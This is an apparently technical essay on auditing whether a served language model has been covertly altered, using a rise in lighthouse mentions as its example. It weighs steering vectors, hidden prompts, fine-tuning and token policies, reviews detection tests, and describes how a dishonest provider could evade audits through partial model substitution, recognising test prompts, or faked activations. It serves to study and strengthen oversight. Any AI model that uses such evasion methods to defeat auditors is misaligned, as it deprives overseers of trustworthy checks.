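If the lighthouse auditor repeats the test on fresh prompts and the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% appears again, the auditor knows that the served model mentions lighthouses more often than the reference model, but not why. Somebody may have amplified a lighthouse feature, but several other changes can produce the same increase.

### Rival causes

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) treats a commercial chatbot as a stack of components, any of which can change what users read. The table applies that idea to mentions of lighthouses.

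| Cause | How it makes lighthouses more common | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped feature or steering vector | Pushes the activations towards the concept during writing | Damaged text, if the push is strong |
| Hidden system prompt | Instructs the model to mention lighthouses, or merely mentions one | Users may extract it, and it adds input tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on example answers that contain lighthouses | None outside the weights |
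| Reward that favoured the word | Reinforces answers that contain it | None outside the weights |
| Retrieved text | Adds search results or documents about lighthouses to the prompt | The retrieved passages |
| Changed token probabilities | Software raises the score of "lighthouse" before each draw | None in the prompt |
| Sampling settings | Make rare words in general more likely | Placebo concepts rise too |

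The last cause, the sampling settings, is the easiest to overlook. The model's scores are divided by the temperature before a token is drawn, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely. If "lighthouse" is a thousandth as likely as the top word at temperature 1, it is about 1/316 as likely at temperature 1.2, a threefold gain relative to that word. Repetition penalties also push a model towards words it hasn't used yet. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of companies that serve open models, mentions a developer whose own service applied such a penalty when the request didn't specify one.

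Causes can also combine. The mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models came from a training reward, but how often users saw them depended heavily on the system prompt.

### Why text alone can't identify the cause

Camargo proves that an altered model and an unaltered model with a runtime policy can produce exactly the same text. A runtime policy here means software that adjusts the model's scores before the sampler draws a token.

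Take one position in one text. Let P(w) be the probability that the unaltered model gives to each possible next token w, and let Q(w) be the probability in the text that users receive. The policy adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of every token. Adding a number to a score multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, so the result is

$$P(w)\,\exp\!\left(\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right) = Q(w)$$

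These values already sum to one, so the served distribution is exactly Q. To raise "lighthouse" from 0.01% to 0.03%, for example, the policy adds about 1.1 to its score and subtracts 0.0002 from every other token's score. A second system with no policy, whose model has the probabilities Q to begin with, gives each token the same probability as the first does. No one could tell the two systems apart from their output, however many samples they took.

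The proof requires P(w) to be above zero wherever Q(w) is, because no finite addition can give a zero-probability token a positive probability. Language models normally give every token some probability, so this condition matters mainly when the system discards unlikely tokens before the policy is applied. The proof also assumes that the auditor sees only the output and that a model with the probabilities Q exists. It covers a single token, but a policy that repeats the adjustment at every position can match whole answers.

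This result shows what is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. To imitate a fine-tuned model on every prompt, a policy would need that model's probabilities at every position, so it would more or less have to run the model. A simple policy, such as adding 1.1 to one word everywhere, leaves a simpler pattern. Camargo argues that the conclusion also applies to hidden prompts, retrieval and steering, but does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models.

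### Access that would narrow it down

Token probabilities alone would not distinguish the two systems in the proof, because both return the same probabilities. They help when the auditor can also run the declared model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) judged them a much stronger signal than text for detecting changed weights, although the same model gave slightly different values on different hardware and software. Even a clear mismatch would not show whether the provider had changed the weights, the prompt or the policy.

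*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks that an auditor could combine to separate more of the causes. One uses a shared random seed, which fixes the noise that the sampler adds to the scores. A trusted copy of the model should then choose the same tokens as the provider, and in the paper's tests it did so more than 98% of the time. The other compares compressed activations from the provider with those of the trusted copy on the same text. If the activations match but the tokens don't, the likely cause is a token policy or the sampler. If the activations differ too, steering, different weights or a hidden prompt become more likely. But a dishonest provider could generate the answer with an altered system and then compute activations for the finished text with the unaltered model.

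Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the provider, because it can sign a record of the weights, policies and code that ran. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Even with a signed record, explaining why the weights make lighthouses more likely to come up would require training records.

A developer can also fine-tune a model to report when something is steering it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) did this with several models, and the best detected 95.5% of cases on concepts left out of training, with no false alarms on clean runs. Even with full access to a model, it is hard to show that a vector works through the concept it is named for. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered a Qwen model to be less sycophantic, using a vector that had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions. The paper also tested 320 vectors built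 from the same example pairs, but with random swaps of which example in each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the original, and all four pointed in much the same direction as it did, with cosine similarities above 0.80. Random directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so outperforming them is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Patterns that shift the odds

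An auditor without inside access can still weigh the possible causes by combining the pattern of hits with how likely each cause was at the outset. If a hidden prompt seems ten times as likely as steering at first, and the observed pattern is five times as common under steering, the hidden prompt is still twice as likely. The public cases suggest that the starting odds should not favour steering. Of Golden Gate Claude, Grok and the goblins, only the first involved a clamped feature, and Anthropic announced it.

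**Spread across subjects.** A constant steering vector acts on every answer, so it should raise the rate of lighthouse mentions in recipes and tax advice alike. A habit learned under one persona should stay mostly with that persona. But fine-tuning can also have wide effects. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on code. Their statistical test distinguished it from the original on Wikipedia passages more than half the time, even when the model had made only one pass through the training data. Grok's edited prompt also affected answers about baseball. Conversely, Camargo points out that an operator could steer only on chosen topics, which would look like a narrow trained habit.

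An equal shift on every rung of a cue ladder doesn't show that steering caused it either. In the theory of Bigelow and colleagues, steering changes a concept's prior odds, while the text in the context supplies evidence that multiplies them. A hidden prompt is part of that text, so if it supplies the same evidence whatever the user asks, it adds a constant to the log-odds, as a steering vector does.

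**Related words and other languages.** In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) boosted features unrelated to the 38 requests they gave several models. With a feature for body positions boosted, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying. Boosting a lighthouse feature might similarly produce a broad pattern, with mentions of beacons and harbours, and of "phare" in French answers. A policy that raises one English token would produce a narrower pattern and leave French answers unchanged. The broad pattern can also come from a hidden prompt, because a model can follow an instruction about lighthouses in French too, or from a policy that scores tokens by meaning. Fine-tuning can produce the narrow pattern, since training examples that repeat one stock phrase can teach a model that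 phrase and little else.

If lighthouses are very common and the text keeps falling into loops, steering becomes a more plausible cause. An instruction can put a lighthouse in every answer without harming the prose, but strong steering often damages it. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from a Qwen model passed a coherence check at steering strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. However, an outside auditor can't test for steering this way, because they can't change the strength of someone else's steering vector.

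Garbled output can come from faulty sampling as well as from steering. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept it from sampling the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and caused obvious syntax errors in code. Clean prose doesn't rule out steering either, since *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a form of steering designed to imitate the effects of a prompt.

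Some steered models also interrupt themselves. McKenzie and colleagues found restarts such as "wait, that's not right" in 7.4% of steered answers from Llama 3.3 70B and in none of 7,892 answers without steering. But in a control experiment, an unsteered model given an off-topic opening restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, so anything that puts stray text into an answer could trigger a restart. A mild amplification may never cause restarts, because the steering was strong enough to ruin most first attempts and the smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers.

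To help distinguish a hidden prompt from a change to the model's activations, the auditor can add "Do not mention lighthouses" to every prompt and run the battery again. If a hidden prompt caused the raised rate, this instruction should often lower it. In preliminary experiments for *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompts that asked for a concept scored close to zero when they came after an instruction to avoid it. Changes to activations seem harder to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, using steering to suppress a concept, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They found that this suppression withstood hostile prompts that defeated suppression by instruction.

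Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model not to mention something can prime it to do so, and that the effect grows after longer distracting text. The reference model therefore needs the same instruction, and only mentions in excess of the reference model's rate count as persistence. A trained habit may also persist despite the instruction.

An instruction that doesn't name the concept avoids priming the model with it. McKenzie and colleagues told Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, and the share of answers in which it restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The first attempts were about as bad as before, so an auditor who uses this kind of instruction should count a mention of the concept even if the model later apologises for it.

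### Testing whether two models differ at all

A different kind of test looks for any change in a model's output, without a suspected concept. Gao and colleagues treat this as a comparison of two samples of text. For each prompt, they measure how similar two responses are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Then they compute

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{SS} + \bar{k}_{RR} - 2\,\bar{k}_{SR}$$

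The first two terms are the average similarities between pairs of responses from the same system, served (S) or reference (R), and the last is the average similarity between pairs with one response from each system. If the systems are identical, the result should be close to zero. Shuffling the responses between the two sets shows how large the result gets by chance.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences came from compressed weights and from watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the choice of tokens. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1.

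Later work found two weaknesses in the test. First, services differ even when their providers are honest. Cai and colleagues warn that different serving software can produce false results, and *API-TAIL* also lists temperatures, penalties and default system prompts as harmless differences. Second, a provider can dilute the evidence by sending only some requests to a different model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of responses from a compressed model and 80% from the original, the test's power fell to about its false-alarm rate of 5%.

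Dilution is even harder to detect when the test allows for harmless differences. *API-TAIL* set the test's threshold high enough to pass a range of legitimate configurations, and the test then had zero power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Its power was also zero in a separate check with ten responses per prompt and substitution rates of up to 25%. These results come from the makers of a rival method, who adapted the test for the comparison. Their own method runs the claimed model locally, adjusts for temperature, and counts the responses that remain too surprising. It detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and settings. Detection also varied with the company that served the substitute. Under ordinary user settings, the method detected an older Qwen release in 69% of audits when an outside provider served it, but in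 none when the developer's own platform did.

A mild intrusion is far more dilute than any of these mixtures. Raising the rate of lighthouse mentions from 0.4% to 0.9% may change only one answer in 200, so a sample of 250 answers would contain about one extra lighthouse. A general test is unlikely to detect that unless the amplification also changes many other words. If the test does flag the model, the auditor learns only that the text differs, because the statistic sums matches over all tokens without recording which ones caused the difference.

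The intrusion test gets its name for the concept from the auditor, who chooses what to count. The mathematics of the general test makes this visible. Suppose we replace the count of matching tokens with a similarity of 1 when both responses mention a lighthouse and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the statistic, averaged over J prompts, becomes

$$\text{MMD} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(r_j^{\text{served}} - r_j^{\text{reference}}\right)^2$$

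Here r_j is each model's rate on prompt j. This version detects only changes in how often lighthouses appear, so it would miss a model swap that left that rate unchanged. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so the ordinary difference in rates is more useful for testing a suspected rise. An auditor who has stored ten responses per prompt can run both tests on them without sampling more.

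### What an audit report should contain

Another auditor should be able to repeat the measurement without writing to the first one. That requires:

- **The system:** its exact name and version, the company that served it, the type of account, and the dates and hours of the requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, who audited unofficial resellers of commercial models, note that passing a check in one period doesn't establish consistency later.
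- **The settings:** system prompt, temperature, other sampling limits, penalties, maximum length, and any setting that the interface hid or ignored.
- **The reference:** which model supplied the natural rate, how it differs from the served model, and whether both answered under the same settings during the same hours.
- **The battery:** every prompt, its source, the screening rules and the rejected prompts. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise known test prompts and answer them with a clean model, so the report should also explain how to draw a new battery.
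- **The detector:** the word list or the judge's full instructions and version, its error rates on each model, and the rules for checking hits by hand.
- **The data:** all responses if possible, and otherwise the hits and responses for each prompt and model, with average lengths and the shares of refusals and incoherent answers.
- **The test:** the hypothesis and the smallest excess of interest, with the date on which the auditor fixed them, the number of concepts examined, the placebo results, the p-value and the interval. Luo and colleagues kept every failed or abandoned run in their record, and an auditor should do the same.
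- **The cause:** which patterns the auditor checked, what they showed, and which rival causes remain.

The conclusion should not go beyond the evidence. Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of substitution only where an endpoint's responses matched the fingerprint of another specific model, and even then they didn't treat the match as proof. For the lighthouse audit, with each hit on a different prompt, a suitable conclusion would be: "The served model mentioned lighthouses in 27 of 3,000 answers to neutral prompts, and the reference model in 12 of 3,000 (one-sided p = 0.012). We did not establish the cause. A hidden prompt, training and steering all remain possible."
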